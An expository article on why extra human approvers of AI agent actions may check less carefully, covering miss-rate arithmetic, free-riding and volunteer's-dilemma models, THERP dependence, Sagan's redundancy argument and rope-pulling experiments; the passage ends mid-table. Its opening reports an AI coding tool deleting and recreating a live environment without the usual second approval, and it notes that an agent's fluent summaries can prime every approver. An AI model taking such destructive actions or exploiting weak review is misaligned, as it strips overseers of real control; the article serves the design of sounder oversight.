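# Declining Diligence Among Redundant Human Approvers

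## What a second or third approval is meant to add

When several people check the same thing, each of them may check it less carefully than a person working alone. The problem arises wherever an organisation relies on repeated checks, in hospitals, factories, nuclear plants and software teams. It now also arises with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks directly on other systems, such as sending payments, editing records or changing software that customers are using. A common safeguard is to make the agent wait until one or more people approve its proposed action. Giving the same check to more than one person to catch more errors is called human redundancy.

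In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud-computing business let an AI coding tool named Kiro make changes to a live system, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. Such a change would normally have needed a second person's approval, but this one did not. Amazon disputes the story. It blames a misconfigured role, which it says could have caused the same trouble with any tool or by hand, and says the event was confined to one service in one region. On either account, the company afterwards made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems that serve customers.

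Under a stricter rule, when the agent proposes to delete and rebuild the environment, the software suspends the action and asks each of three engineers to approve it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for company AI systems, describes this kind of approval gate. Approval lets the action continue and rejection terminates it. If nobody answers in time, the action ends or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation has configured the gate. The design's examples of actions that merit a gate include making high-value payments, permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

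Nobody proposes to guard every action in this way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats human approval of each step as impossible once agents carry out long chains of actions, and ties approvals to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends approval by several agents for moderate stakes and additional human approval for high stakes, but doesn't specify how many humans. The glossary entry *dual authorization* from NIST, the US standards institute, calls for at least two authorised people, each able to detect incorrect or unauthorised procedures. NIST's control for system changes, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization*, adds that both people need the skill to judge the change and are accountable for it.

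Rules that require a second or third approval have two purposes. The first is to stop a dishonest insider from acting alone, which is why NIST advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, so that two people find it harder to collude. The second, which matters more here, is to catch honest errors. A colleague who signs without looking gives little protection against either problem.

### The unanimity rule and its arithmetic

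An approver here is a person who must consent before an action can go ahead. Under a unanimity rule, every approver must consent, so any one of them can stop the action. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) describes a similar process for releasing AI systems, in which safety review, legal compliance and expert criteria often act as gates, and failure at a single critical gate is enough to block deployment. The paper calls such a process "conservative by design".

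One kind of error under the rule is a miss, the approval of an item that an approver should have stopped. The miss rate is the share of bad items that get approved, and the detection rate, the share caught, is one minus the miss rate. The other kind of error is a false veto, the refusal of an acceptable item.

Suppose each approver misses a bad action with probability m. The action gets through only if all n approvers miss it, which has probability mⁿ if their misses are independent. With m at 10%, adding approvers who check no better than the first reduces the share of bad actions that get through to 1% with two approvers and 0.1% with three.

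False vetoes multiply too, to the organisation's cost. If each approver wrongly refuses a good action with probability f, the action passes all of them with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. With f at 5%, a good action has a 95% chance of passing one approver, about 90% of passing two and about 86% of passing three. To see the two effects together, take 10,000 proposed actions of which 100 are bad:

| Approvers | Bad actions approved (of 100) | Good actions refused (of 9,900) |
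|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 495 |
| 2 | 1 | 965 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1,412 |

The second approver prevents nine bad actions but causes 470 extra refusals, or about 52 for each bad action stopped. The third prevents less than one more bad action and causes about 447 more refusals, or almost 500 for each bad action stopped. Even if the multiplication holds perfectly, a third approver is worth having only where a bad action does several hundred times the damage of a wrongful refusal. That may well be true of deleting a live database, but it is unlikely to be true of a routine purchase.

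Under a majority rule, where any two of the three could approve an action, 2.8% of bad actions would pass instead of the 0.1% that pass under unanimity, but so would more than 99% of good ones. An organisation would choose unanimity if it feared bad actions far more than delay.

Requiring another approval also has drawbacks beyond refusals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) says that stop-points for human review reduce risk "at the cost of speed and scalability". NIST's control for privileged commands, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, includes a caution about emergencies, when waiting for a second person can endanger the public. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service's *Understanding when a check adds value to medication processes* lists among the limits of a second medication check that it takes extra staff time, causes interruptions and is impossible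 for someone who works alone.

The claimed benefit of a second check can be very large. HealthyWA's *Independent double checks*, a poster for hospital staff in Western Australia, says that double checks detect "up to 95% of errors". The words "up to" matter, because a table in ECRI's *Independent double checks* lists 95% for a 2001 test that used seeded errors (known faults placed in the work to see whether checkers catch them), but 58% for a review of drug errors in anaesthesia.

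### Two ways the multiplication can fail

Everything above assumes that the approvers' misses are independent. Two events are independent when neither affects the other; the Psychonomic Society's *When two talking heads are better than two flips of a coin* gives the example of a coin tossed in Romania today and a penny tossed in England tomorrow. The probability that two approvers both miss is the probability that the first misses, times the probability that the second misses given that the first has missed. The product is m² only if that second factor is still m. Dependence is the degree to which one approver's miss makes another's miss on the same item more likely. At the extreme, where the second approver misses everything the first missed, the joint miss rate stays at 10% and the second approval adds only false vetoes.

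This dependence can arise even when everyone works as hard as before. Three engineers with the same training, reading the same incomplete description of a change, tend to overlook the same fault. Engineers call a single fault that defeats all the redundant parts at once a common-mode error. The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the idea to guarding nuclear sites, and Farnam Street, a website on decision-making, quotes his warning that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact".

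The other failure is a loss of effort. Each approver looks less closely because the others are looking too, so m itself goes up and they miss a fault they might have caught had they looked properly. Two psychological effects may be involved. Social loafing is lower individual effort on a shared task than on the same task done alone. Diffusion of responsibility is a weaker sense of personal duty to act when others could act as well. Either can occur without the other. For example, an approver may feel fully responsible but still skim because they trust a colleague's review.

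*Checking, checks, second checks, double checks and independent checks*, an article from the safety consultancy Human Reliability, describes how two checkers can rely on each other. The first relies on the second to catch any mistakes, the second presumes that the first did the job well, and neither checks properly. The article also includes a secondhand story about a task to which managers kept adding checks until there were seven, with the caveat that the number may have grown in the retelling. All seven checks were done together, and each person probably presumed that someone else in the group was checking properly.

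Conte and Jacobs, in *Redundant systems influences on performance*, describe two conflicting views of redundancy. The engineering view is that safety increases linearly with the number of backups. The social-psychological view is that people in a redundant system adjust their motivation to how reliable they think the other parts are. Unlike a backup generator, a second approver may perform worse because he or she knows there is a first.

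A third term, automation bias, is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, and it involves both kinds of failure. When an AI agent submits a proposed payment with a fluent explanation of why it is due, an approver saves effort by accepting the explanation. But all the approvers have received the same explanation, so if it is wrong, they are likely to make the same mistake.

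Low effort and shared blind spots call for different remedies, and an organisation that confuses them may waste money. If approvers are making too little effort, it makes sense to work on motive and accountability, for instance by recording who approved what and testing each person with seeded errors. These measures don't help three diligent people who share a blind spot. They need different information or expertise, so one might read the code, another might know the customers, and a third might see the agent's log instead of its summary. That variety doesn't help if the approvers aren't looking. In principle, measurement can distinguish the two problems. When effort has dropped, each person misses more errors as one of several approvers than when working alone, whereas shared blind spots leave individual miss rates unchanged but concentrate the misses on the same items.

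Shared mistakes and reduced effort also differ in how much harm they can do. Under a unanimity rule, shared mistakes can at worst make an extra approver useless, because adding another person who can refuse cannot let through anything the others would have stopped. Reduced effort can make review worse than it was before the extra approver joined, since the original approvers may relax by more than the newcomer contributes.

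*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) restates Sagan's list of problems with redundancy, which includes overcompensation as well as common-mode error and "social shirking". Overcompensation occurs when added protection tempts people into greater risks. For example, a team might give its agent more dangerous jobs because three people have to approve them. This changes the behavior of the people who send requests, and it could happen even if the approvers worked perfectly. None of the three problems settles the case against redundancy. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, and Sagan acknowledges, that such arguments are a reason to think carefully about the number of guards but do not show that more guards would bring no substantial benefit.

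### Parallel or in sequence, independent or primed

Lassalle notes in *Two heads are (not) better than one* that a second person may do the same task in parallel with the first or in series. If three engineers must approve a request, it can go to all of them at once, or it can go to the first, then to the second with the first's approval, and so on.

If approvers judge independently, reviewing in sequence rather than in parallel does not change the final miss rate, but it does change what each person sees. In the example of 10,000 actions, each approver working in parallel sees one bad action in 100. In a sequence, the first approver removes 90 of the 100 bad actions, so the second sees a bad one about once in 940 requests and the third about once in 8,900. The third approver could go for months without seeing anything wrong, and might reasonably conclude that there is never anything to find.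 Sequential review saves labour because later approvers do not review what earlier ones refused, but the waiting times add up, whereas in parallel the organisation waits only for the slowest approver.

An independent double-check is one that someone makes from the original information, without hearing or seeing the first checker's result. In the strict version, which the Institute for Safe Medication Practices recommends and Patient Safety Solutions describes, two qualified people assess the question separately and compare conclusions only after both have finished. In a primed double-check, the second person checks after the first has shared details or conclusions. Human Reliability gives the example "Can you check this is morphine 5mg?", which includes the expected answer. Priming risks confirmation bias, the habit of finding what one already expects. The wording on the Western Australian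 poster avoids this by asking the colleague to check that the medication and dose are correct, without naming either.

People who check at the same time may prime each other by talking, while people who check in sequence may be independent if the software hides earlier decisions. In practice, a sequence makes priming easy, because the third approver can infer that two people have already approved the request. Patient Safety Solutions also reports doubt that double-checking is ever truly independent in real settings, however carefully an organisation defines the procedure. When the request comes from an AI agent, even approvers who never communicate have all been primed by the agent if they read only its summary.

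What another approval adds also depends on what the approver compares. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) define a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources, such as a prescription and the label on an infusion bag. They separate this from work that requires critical thinking, such as judging whether the prescription itself is right, although people often call that double-checking too. Approving an agent's payment usually involves both comparing the amount with the invoice, which requires only attention, and judging whether the company should be paying this supplier at all. An approver who has only the agent's account lacks a second source and so can't make even the comparison.

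Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the multiplication holds in practice, each addressing a different part of the question. Mathematical models show what follows if approvers respond to one another in a given way, but not whether people actually respond that way. Laboratory experiments can isolate the cause because the researcher controls who believes that others are checking, but the tasks are short and often artificial, and mistakes have few consequences. Trials that randomly assign nurses to check alone or in pairs are closer to working conditions and still allow a fair comparison. Observers on hospital wards see how staff follow the rule during a busy shift, but they cannot easily tell what a second check achieved, because nurses may reserve their most careful checks for the most dangerous drugs. Records from mammography, inspection and code review cover many cases with real consequences,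 but a fault that everyone missed may never be recorded. Case reports trace in detail how a bad action passed every approver, but they can't show how often this happens, because cases in which a second person caught the error seldom produce a report.

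## Models of effort and shared mistakes among approvers

When approvers check less carefully because they have colleagues, the team may catch more or fewer bad actions than one person would, depending on how much effort checking takes and who suffers when a bad action goes through. A small model with hypothetical numbers shows how.

### When extra approvers change nothing

Suppose that n approvers review a bad action. Approver i spends effort eᵢ on it, and each unit of effort lowers that person's payoff by c, through lost time or tedium. The approver misses the fault with probability exp(−eᵢ), so a miss is certain with no effort, and each unit of effort cuts its probability to about 37% of what it was. If the approvers' misses are independent given their efforts, the action passes all of them with probability exp(−E), where E is their total effort. If it passes, each approver loses b, which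 might be a weekend spent restoring a database.

Approver i wants to keep the expected loss plus the cost of effort as low as possible:

b × exp(−E) + c × eᵢ

Extra effort costs c per unit and reduces the expected loss at the rate b × exp(−E). The approver keeps checking while the saving exceeds the cost and stops when the two are equal, when exp(−E) = c/b, or E = ln(b/c). The team is then in a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own.

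In equilibrium, total effort is ln(b/c) and a bad action passes with probability c/b, however many approvers there are. If b is ten times c, the joint miss rate is 10%. But if the approvers split the effort equally, each person's own miss rate rises from 10% when working alone to 32% as one of two, 46% as one of three and 63% as one of five. The equilibrium fixes only the total effort, so one approver might also do all the work while the others sign without checking.

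The same calculation implies that when an agent becomes more reliable, just as many bad actions can get through, because the approvers put in less effort. An approver can't tell in advance which requests are bad, so b has to be the personal loss multiplied by the share of requests that are bad. Suppose the loss is 1,000 times c. If one request in 100 is bad, b is ten times c and the approvers miss 10% of the bad ones, so one bad action gets through per 1,000 requests. If the agent improves until one request in 500 is bad, b is only twice c and the approvers miss half of the bad ones, so the rate is still one per 1,000.

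If, instead, each approver loses b for missing a fault, even when a colleague catches it, approver i minimises b × exp(−eᵢ) + c × eᵢ, which doesn't depend on the colleagues' efforts. Each person misses at the rate c/b, and the joint miss rate is (c/b)ⁿ, or 1% with two approvers when c/b is 10%. To get the full benefit of multiplying the individual miss rates, the organisation has to find out who missed what. It could plant errors, or it could collect every approver's verdict before revealing any of them, so that if one person refuses, it can see who approved. A laboratory experiment on individual feedback, described below, bears on whether people respond this way.

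### Free riding on a careful colleague

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* obtains the same result for programmers and system administrators who jointly keep a computer system working. It treats reliability as a public good, which benefits everyone regardless of who provides it, and distinguishes three ways in which people's efforts can combine. In the total-effort case, reliability depends on the sum of the efforts, as when a city's defence depends on how much work its builders put into a wall. In the weakest-link case, it depends on the smallest effort, as when attackers will cross the wall at its lowest point. In the best-shot case, it depends on the largest effort, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

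The exponential model above is an example of the total-effort case, and Varian finds the same equilibrium in the best-shot case. If everyone is identical, total effort stays constant as people join, but the total that would be best for the group rises because each failure harms more people. With b still ten times c, two approvers acting for their joint benefit would let through 5% of bad actions, and five would let through 2%.

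When approvers have different ratios of benefit to cost, the one with the highest ratio does all the checking. If a request needs approval from the engineer on call, who will have to repair any damage, and from two people in other teams, then in equilibrium the engineer reads the request and the other two sign it without reading. Adding an approver helps only if that person has more at stake, or can check with less effort, than anyone already on the list. A larger group is more likely to include such a person, which is why Varian finds that reliability improves with group size when costs vary.

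The weakest-link case would fit approvers who each examine a different part of a request, so that no colleague can catch a mistake one of them misses. Reliability then depends on the person with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost, and a larger team is more likely to contain someone who barely cares. However, dividing the request this way prevents free riding. If the approvers are identical, each makes the effort that is best for the group in the best of the possible equilibria.

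Varian also considers people who act in turn, where the second can see how much effort the first has made. Suppose the engineer on call has a b/c of 10 and a reviewer from another team has a b/c of 5. If they choose at the same time, the engineer does the work and 10% of bad actions pass. If the engineer goes first and does nothing, the reviewer will do enough to bring the miss rate down to 20%. With c set at 1, her expected loss from doing nothing is 2 (a 20% chance of losing 10), compared with 3.3 from doing the work herself (a 10% chance of losing 10, plus 2.3 of effort). She therefore does nothing, and the miss rate doubles. If the reviewer goes first instead, he does nothing, she does the work, and the rate returns to 10%. Varian therefore recommends that the person with the lower ratio go first. This applies only where the second person can see the first person's effort. An approver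 who sees the word "approved" learns little about the effort behind it, although a time stamp four seconds after the request suggests there was not much.

As a remedy, Varian proposes fining whoever can prevent failure most cheaply an amount equal to everyone else's losses from the failure. In the example with two identical approvers, the fine would double one approver's potential loss and bring the miss rate to 5%, with no effort from the other. An organisation that took the argument literally would appoint one accountable approver and drop the second signature.

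The exact cancellation in these examples comes from the assumed cost of checking. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) allows any cost that rises ever more steeply as the miss rate falls. Each monitor still misses more as the team grows, but the joint miss rate falls if the elasticity of the marginal cost of monitoring is above 1 and rises if it is below 1. This elasticity is roughly the percentage by which the cost of a further small improvement rises when the miss rate falls by 1%. The exponential model has an elasticity of exactly 1, the boundary between the two cases.

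The following joint miss rates apply Cheng's condition to costs with a constant elasticity, scaled so that a lone approver always misses 10%:

| Elasticity of marginal cost | One approver | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 21.5% | 25.1% | 27.8% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.2% |
| Effort unaffected by colleagues | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |

With an elasticity of 2, the last stages of a thorough check take a great deal of effort, so an approver saves a lot by relaxing slightly and has little reason to relax further. The second approver then removes about half the misses instead of nine-tenths. The row for 0.5, in which redundancy backfires, requires a task where a finite amount of effort can make the check perfect. Cheng assumes that perfection takes infinite effort, so under Cheng's assumptions such a low elasticity could hold over only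 part of the range. Cheng proves that more checkers can make a system less reliable, but gives no data on how the effort required changes with thoroughness in any real job.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Sometimes a check is all or nothing. An approver either opens the log behind an agent's summary, where the fault is obvious, or doesn't. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this type of situation as a game in which one volunteer can secure a benefit for everybody by taking on a burden alone. Each player would rather someone else did it, but they all lose if nobody does. No choice is best regardless of what the others do, because opening the log is worth the trouble only if nobody else does.

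A lone approver who would lose b from a bad action checks the log, since b is greater than c, the effort of checking. With two or more approvers, there are equilibria in which exactly one person checks, but people who haven't conferred can't know who it should be. In the only equilibrium that treats them all alike, each person skips the check with the same probability q. People will choose at random only if checking and skipping leave them equally well off on average. Someone who skips loses b if all n − 1 colleagues skip too, which happens with probability qⁿ⁻¹, so the expected loss from skipping is bqⁿ⁻¹. Setting this equal to c gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)), and the probability that nobody checks is qⁿ.

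With c/b at 0.1, the chance that nobody checks is 0 with one approver, 1% with two, 3.2% with three and 5.6% with five, and it approaches 10% in a very large group. Two approvers are therefore worse than one here, although 1% may look like a success to anyone who expected each person to miss 10%. Adding approvers also doesn't reduce the average loss to each, which remains c, the same as if they opened the log every time. This fits Diekmann's remark that payoffs in this equilibrium are very low.

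Diekmann links the outcome to diffusion of responsibility, which the psychologists Darley and Latané had described in 1968. In the game, though, the result occurs because each player correctly calculates that someone else may act, not because anyone feels less responsible. *Let George Do It* discusses the model alongside Mancur Olson's more general claim that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of the best supply of any collective good. Experimenters have found better support for the idea that individuals volunteer less in larger groups than for the idea that the group as a whole fails more often.

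Diekmann finds that it is clear what a rational player should do only when the players can communicate freely. Approvers could talk and agree on who will open the log. But the three approvals would then rest on one person's check, and the conversation might prime everyone who took part.

### How real approvers depart from the models

These calculations assume that approvers care about a miss only if it lets a bad action through. Many nurses and engineers would also be ashamed of signing something dangerous, even if a colleague stopped it in time. This sense of professional duty works like a private penalty for one's own miss, and it can matter without being the dominant motive. In the exponential model, if half of an approver's motive is the damage and half is duty, with the total still ten times c, a lone approver misses 10% as before. Each of two approvers misses 17%, and together they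 let through 2.9%. If duty makes up only a tenth of the motive, each of the two misses 28%, and together they let through 8%.

The models also assume knowledge that approvers rarely have. An approver may not know how carefully the others check or how much damage a bad action would do. People who work together for years acquire reputations, which a single-round game leaves out. Many people also check out of habit instead of deciding how much effort each request needs, so adding a colleague might not change how thoroughly they check at first but might change it considerably after a year.

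Other departures from the model raise the joint miss rate. In the model, each approver loses the full b, however many people signed. If the organisation spreads the blame so that each of n approvers loses b/n, the joint miss rate becomes n × c/b, or 20% with two approvers and 50% with five. The cost of effort may also rise. An organisation that starts to require two approvals without hiring anyone gives each person twice as many requests to read. If that doubles the cost of reading each request carefully, the joint miss rate doubles too. Bunn raises a similar concern about guards at nuclear plants, who may be overtired if managers increase the number on duty by lengthening shifts. Some evidence, including interviews with guards, suggested that this had happened at some American plants after the attacks of September 2001.

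There is also some direct testimony that checkers rely on each other. *Check Mate* (Watson and Sides, 2018) describes a safety review for a British nuclear operator where two-person checks had become a superficial routine. Some staff believed that someone else would spot any errors, and people checking a senior colleague's work might not raise concerns. The weak checks also led operators to think less of safety-critical checks in general, including independent ones. The paper gives no detection rates, so it supports the idea that individual effort falls but doesn't show whether pairs at the plant caught fewer errors than one person would have.

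### How far detection can fall

It is possible to say how much slackening an organisation can tolerate without knowing why people slacken. Let a person working alone detect a share p of bad actions, and let each of n independent approvers detect a share p′. Together the n approvers detect 1 − (1 − p′)ⁿ. This exceeds p only if

p′ > 1 − (1 − p)^(1/n)

If a lone approver catches 66% of bad actions, two approvers do better as long as each catches more than 42%. With three the threshold is 30%, and with five it is 19%. A trial described below, which compared single nurses with pairs, provides real figures for the formula.

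Two independent approvers do worse than one only if each person's miss rate rises above the square root of what it was alone, and a mild loss of diligence won't do that. For an approver who catches 90% of problems alone, the threshold for each of two is a catch rate of 68%, which is exactly what the exponential model predicts. An approver who catches 99% alone could fall to 90%, missing ten times as many problems, before the second person became useless.

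### Bad actions that are hard for everyone

The break-even formula requires approvers' misses to be independent, but even diligent approvers may tend to miss the same bad actions simply because some faults are harder to see than others. Suppose each approver has a 10% chance of missing any bad action in the easier half and a 70% chance of missing any in the harder half. The average miss rate is 40%, so if misses were independent, two approvers would both miss 16% of bad actions. With these rates, they both miss 1% of the easier half and 49% of the harder half, or 25% overall.

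The gap of nine percentage points is the variance of the miss rate across items. Each item's miss rate is 30 points above or below the average, and 0.3 squared is 0.09. In general, if two approvers find the same items difficult to the same degree, their joint miss rate is the square of the average miss rate plus the variance. This rate is as low as multiplying their average miss rates would suggest only when all items are equally hard.

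Each additional approver helps less than the one before. Three approvers miss 17.2% of the bad actions, whereas multiplying their individual miss rates would give 6.4%. Five miss 8.4%, whereas multiplying would give 1%. Of the bad actions that pass two approvers, 98% come from the hard half. An organisation that tested its approvers with easy seeded errors, such as a payment with an extra zero, would measure a miss rate of 10%, infer a joint miss rate of 1% for two approvers, and underestimate the true rate by a factor of 25.

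Adding a second approver with different strengths can help much more than adding one similar to the first. For example, one approver might be a database specialist and the other might know the customers, so that bad actions that are hard for one to catch are easy for the other. Suppose each approver misses 40% of bad actions on average, but for every bad action one of them has a 10% chance of missing it and the other has a 70% chance. Both then miss only 7%, compared with 16% if their misses were independent. Approvers whose strengths complement each other this well must be rare.

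### The dependence levels in human reliability analysis

Safety engineers have long needed a number for dependence, because a nuclear plant risk assessment that multiplied small error probabilities as if the errors were independent would produce unrealistically low totals. The best-known numbers come from the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, a draft for the US nuclear regulator. The handbook uses five points to represent a continuum of dependence. It also covers human redundancy, with a table of estimated probabilities that a checker will miss someone else's error.

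Let k be the probability that a person fails at a task when nothing links it to an earlier one. Each THERP level gives a formula for the probability of failure once the earlier task has failed. Applied to two approvers with a miss rate of 10% each, the formulas give:

| Dependence | Second approver's miss rate after a first miss | With k = 10% | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
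| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.45% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

All five levels of dependence are mixtures of independence and complete dependence. Under low dependence, for example, the second approver copies the first one's miss in one case out of 20 and otherwise judges independently. So however diligent the second approver is, they will repeat at least a twentieth of the first one's misses under low dependence, a seventh under moderate dependence and half under high dependence.

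Dependence therefore raises the joint miss rate by a larger factor when approvers are already good. Low dependence raises the joint rate from 1% to 1.45% when each person misses 10%, but raises it sixfold, from 0.01% to 0.06%, when each misses 1%. The unequal difficulty in the earlier example corresponds to a weight of 37.5% on complete dependence, between moderate and high on the THERP scale, even though those approvers had no contact.

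An analyst judges the level from qualitative considerations such as how closely the tasks are related in function and space and how soon one follows the other. The percentages attached to the levels are also judgements. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that they have no documented technical basis and that the handbook recommended revising them when data became available. Analysts have nevertheless used the equations unchanged for more than 40 years.

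Yang and Park made initial estimates of the percentages from the errors of student operators on a nuclear plant simulator. For eight pairs of actions in a reactor start-up, the estimated weight on complete dependence ran from 20% to 100%, all above THERP's moderate level of 14%. This is too little evidence to conclude that THERP is too optimistic. Each estimate rests on just one or two trials in which both actions failed, out of 12 to 16, and the calculation takes the basic error rate of 0.1% from another method instead of measuring it. Both actions in a pair also came from the same operator, whose confusion could easily carry over from one step to the next, so the results are of little use for estimating dependence between two approvers. Neither scheme allows for negative dependence, which complementary experts might show, because THERP's scale starts at zero and Yang and Park set any negative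 estimate to zero.

In a newer method from the NRC, the American nuclear regulator, the analyst considers how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. The analyst first decides whether the two failures are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between, and for the intermediate cases works out how the changed circumstances affect the second task. For approvers, this seems more useful than picking one of five levels. The first approver's signature may change what the second one sees, expects or has time to do, and an organisation can find out which.

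Reduced effort and dependence between approvers also compound each other. If a lone approver's detection rate is 66%, two independent approvers must each detect more than 42% for the pair to outperform one person. This threshold rises to 45% under moderate dependence and 54% under high dependence. If each approver's detection rate fell from 66% to 50% in a pair, an independent pair would therefore still outperform a lone approver, but a highly dependent pair would do worse.

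### Sagan's argument and the replies to it

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to post more guards at American nuclear facilities. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) warned that adding guards could increase the danger they were meant to reduce. Sagan's three mechanisms, listed earlier, don't all apply equally to approvers.

Sagan explains common-mode error with jet engines, in a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode and destroy them. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures are destructive. If each engine fails on one flight in 1,000, a figure added here for illustration, an aircraft with one engine loses all power on 10 flights in 10,000. With two engines this falls to 8, but with three it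 rises to 12. Boeing used a calculation of this type to decide that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more.

For guards, the equivalent of an exploding engine is a recruit who works for the attackers. This part of Sagan's argument has much less force for approvals, because an extra guard can open a gate alone, while an extra approver under a unanimity rule can't approve anything alone. An approver can still do damage by influencing others, for instance when a senior manager signs first and juniors suppress their doubts. Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, divides related failures into those caused by another failure and those that share an external cause. The manager's influence would belong to the first type, and a misleading summary that deceives every approver would belong to the second.

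Sagan's numerical example of social shirking, which Bunn describes, gives a single guard an effectiveness of 75% and takes 15 percentage points off every guard's effectiveness for each one added. Bunn objects that the result depends heavily on this subtraction, and tries instead multiplying individual effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each added guard. The combined effectiveness then works out as follows:

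| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's figures, two or three guards do better than one. Security collapses only with more guards, when subtraction eventually leaves each guard with no effectiveness. Bunn considers multiplication more plausible, since many facilities around the world employ large numbers of guards and their managers evidently don't believe that six are worthless. This is weak evidence because managers could be mistaken, but there was no public data on the strength of the effect to check their judgment against. Bunn adds that having more guards can also improve each guard's performance. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to be outgunned,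 and a larger force might persuade them to stay.

Sagan attributes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 to overcompensation. A joint in the shuttle's booster had two O-rings, and engineers feared that cold weather would stop the first from sealing. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, had supported a postponement, but they changed their minds after an official reminded them of the second ring. The cold disabled both. The sociologist Diane Vaughan instead attributes the decision to rules and an engineering culture that had made risky launches acceptable unless someone could prove them extremely unsafe. It is hard to distinguish these explanations with evidence from only one launch. Overcompensation can cancel the benefit of adding a second approver. If the second approver cuts the miss rate from 10% to 4.6%, but the team responds by letting its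 agent propose a little over twice as many bad actions, about as many will get through as before.

Ghaffarzadegan put the three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guarded facility, where administrators hire more guards whenever the public perceives that security is too low. Common-mode error made the system backfire, because each wave of hiring increased the number of infiltrators and exceeded the administrators' capacity to supervise. Shirking didn't reverse the benefit of more guards by itself, but it made the guards less efficient, which worsened the effect of common-mode error. Overcompensation didn't cause backfiring either, but it left the facility vulnerable to common-mode error. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms can together make added security backfire, but it doesn't establish that this happens in real facilities, because the strength of each mechanism is assumed.

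Other critics dispute the analogy itself. Yellman contends that the pitfalls of redundancy have received too much emphasis. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Apostolakis doubts that additional guards amount to redundancy, since each guard may not be able to perform the whole required function. The same doubt applies to an approver from the legal department who has to sign a database change. He may be a useful specialist, but he doesn't duplicate the engineer, so an organisation would be wrong to count their signatures as two chances to catch a technical fault.

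Some organisations in industry behave like the administrators in the simulation, who respond to every shortfall by hiring. Watson and Sides observe that organisations often add a check as a "knee-jerk" reaction to an accident, without considering how the check might fail or affect other tasks. Under their framework for human checking, an organisation would define what kind of check it means, use a risk assessment to decide whether and where it needs one, design the training and procedures to match, and consider how reliable the check can realistically be.

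Reliability is the hardest of these to establish, and Bunn suggests measuring it with the mock attacks that American nuclear facilities already stage to test their guards. Comparing the results for forces of different sizes would help show whether additional guards still add protection. But guards know when an exercise is under way and are least likely to shirk then. Approvers are easier to test, because testers can plant an error among their ordinary requests without warning.

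## Experiments on social loafing and diffusion of responsibility

Under the exponential model, two approvers who cared only about the damage from a bad action would each make half the effort of one working alone. In laboratory experiments on pulling and shouting, people also made less effort when working with others, but the drop was far less than half. But in the best-known experiment on emergencies, each person became so much less likely to help when others were present that extra bystanders would have barely raised the chance of anyone helping.

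### Pulling ropes and shouting

In the 1880s Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, measured how hard people pulled alone and in groups. *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latané, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports that one person averaged 63 kg, three together pulled 160 kg and eight pulled 248 kg. The group of eight therefore pulled only 49% as much per person as someone pulling alone. Psychologists long knew this work only from a short German summary published in 1927. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) describes the original article, in which the comparison of individuals with groups was a secondary interest. Ringelmann attributed the loss to poor coordination, though he knew that motivation could also matter.

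People pulling a rope together lose some force if they pull at slightly different moments, even if they all try their hardest. Approvers don't need to synchronise anything, so only the loss of effort is relevant to them. Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, isolated that loss. They first tested 102 male students in real groups of up to six. Then they blindfolded 36 others, one at a time, and put each at the front of the rope with up to five assistants behind him who only pretended to pull. One assistant made the rope sway slightly and there were occasional sounds of exertion, and none of the students became suspicious. Since each was pulling alone, any drop in force had to come from reduced effort.

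In Latané and colleagues' first experiment, groups of six male students clapped and cheered as loudly as they could for five seconds at a time. Output per person fell to 71% of the solo level in pairs, 51% in fours and 40% in sixes. Some of this drop could have come from sound waves partly cancelling one another, so in a second experiment the students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of six people shouting, which kept them from hearing themselves or anyone else. On some trials, one student shouted alone while believing that others were shouting with him.

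The table compares the real groups with the sham ones, taking a person's output alone as 100%:

| Task and group size | Output per person in a real group | Output of a person who only believed he was in a group |
|---|---|---|
| Rope, two people | 91% | 90% |
| Rope, three people | 82% | 85% |
| Rope, six people | 78% | 86% |
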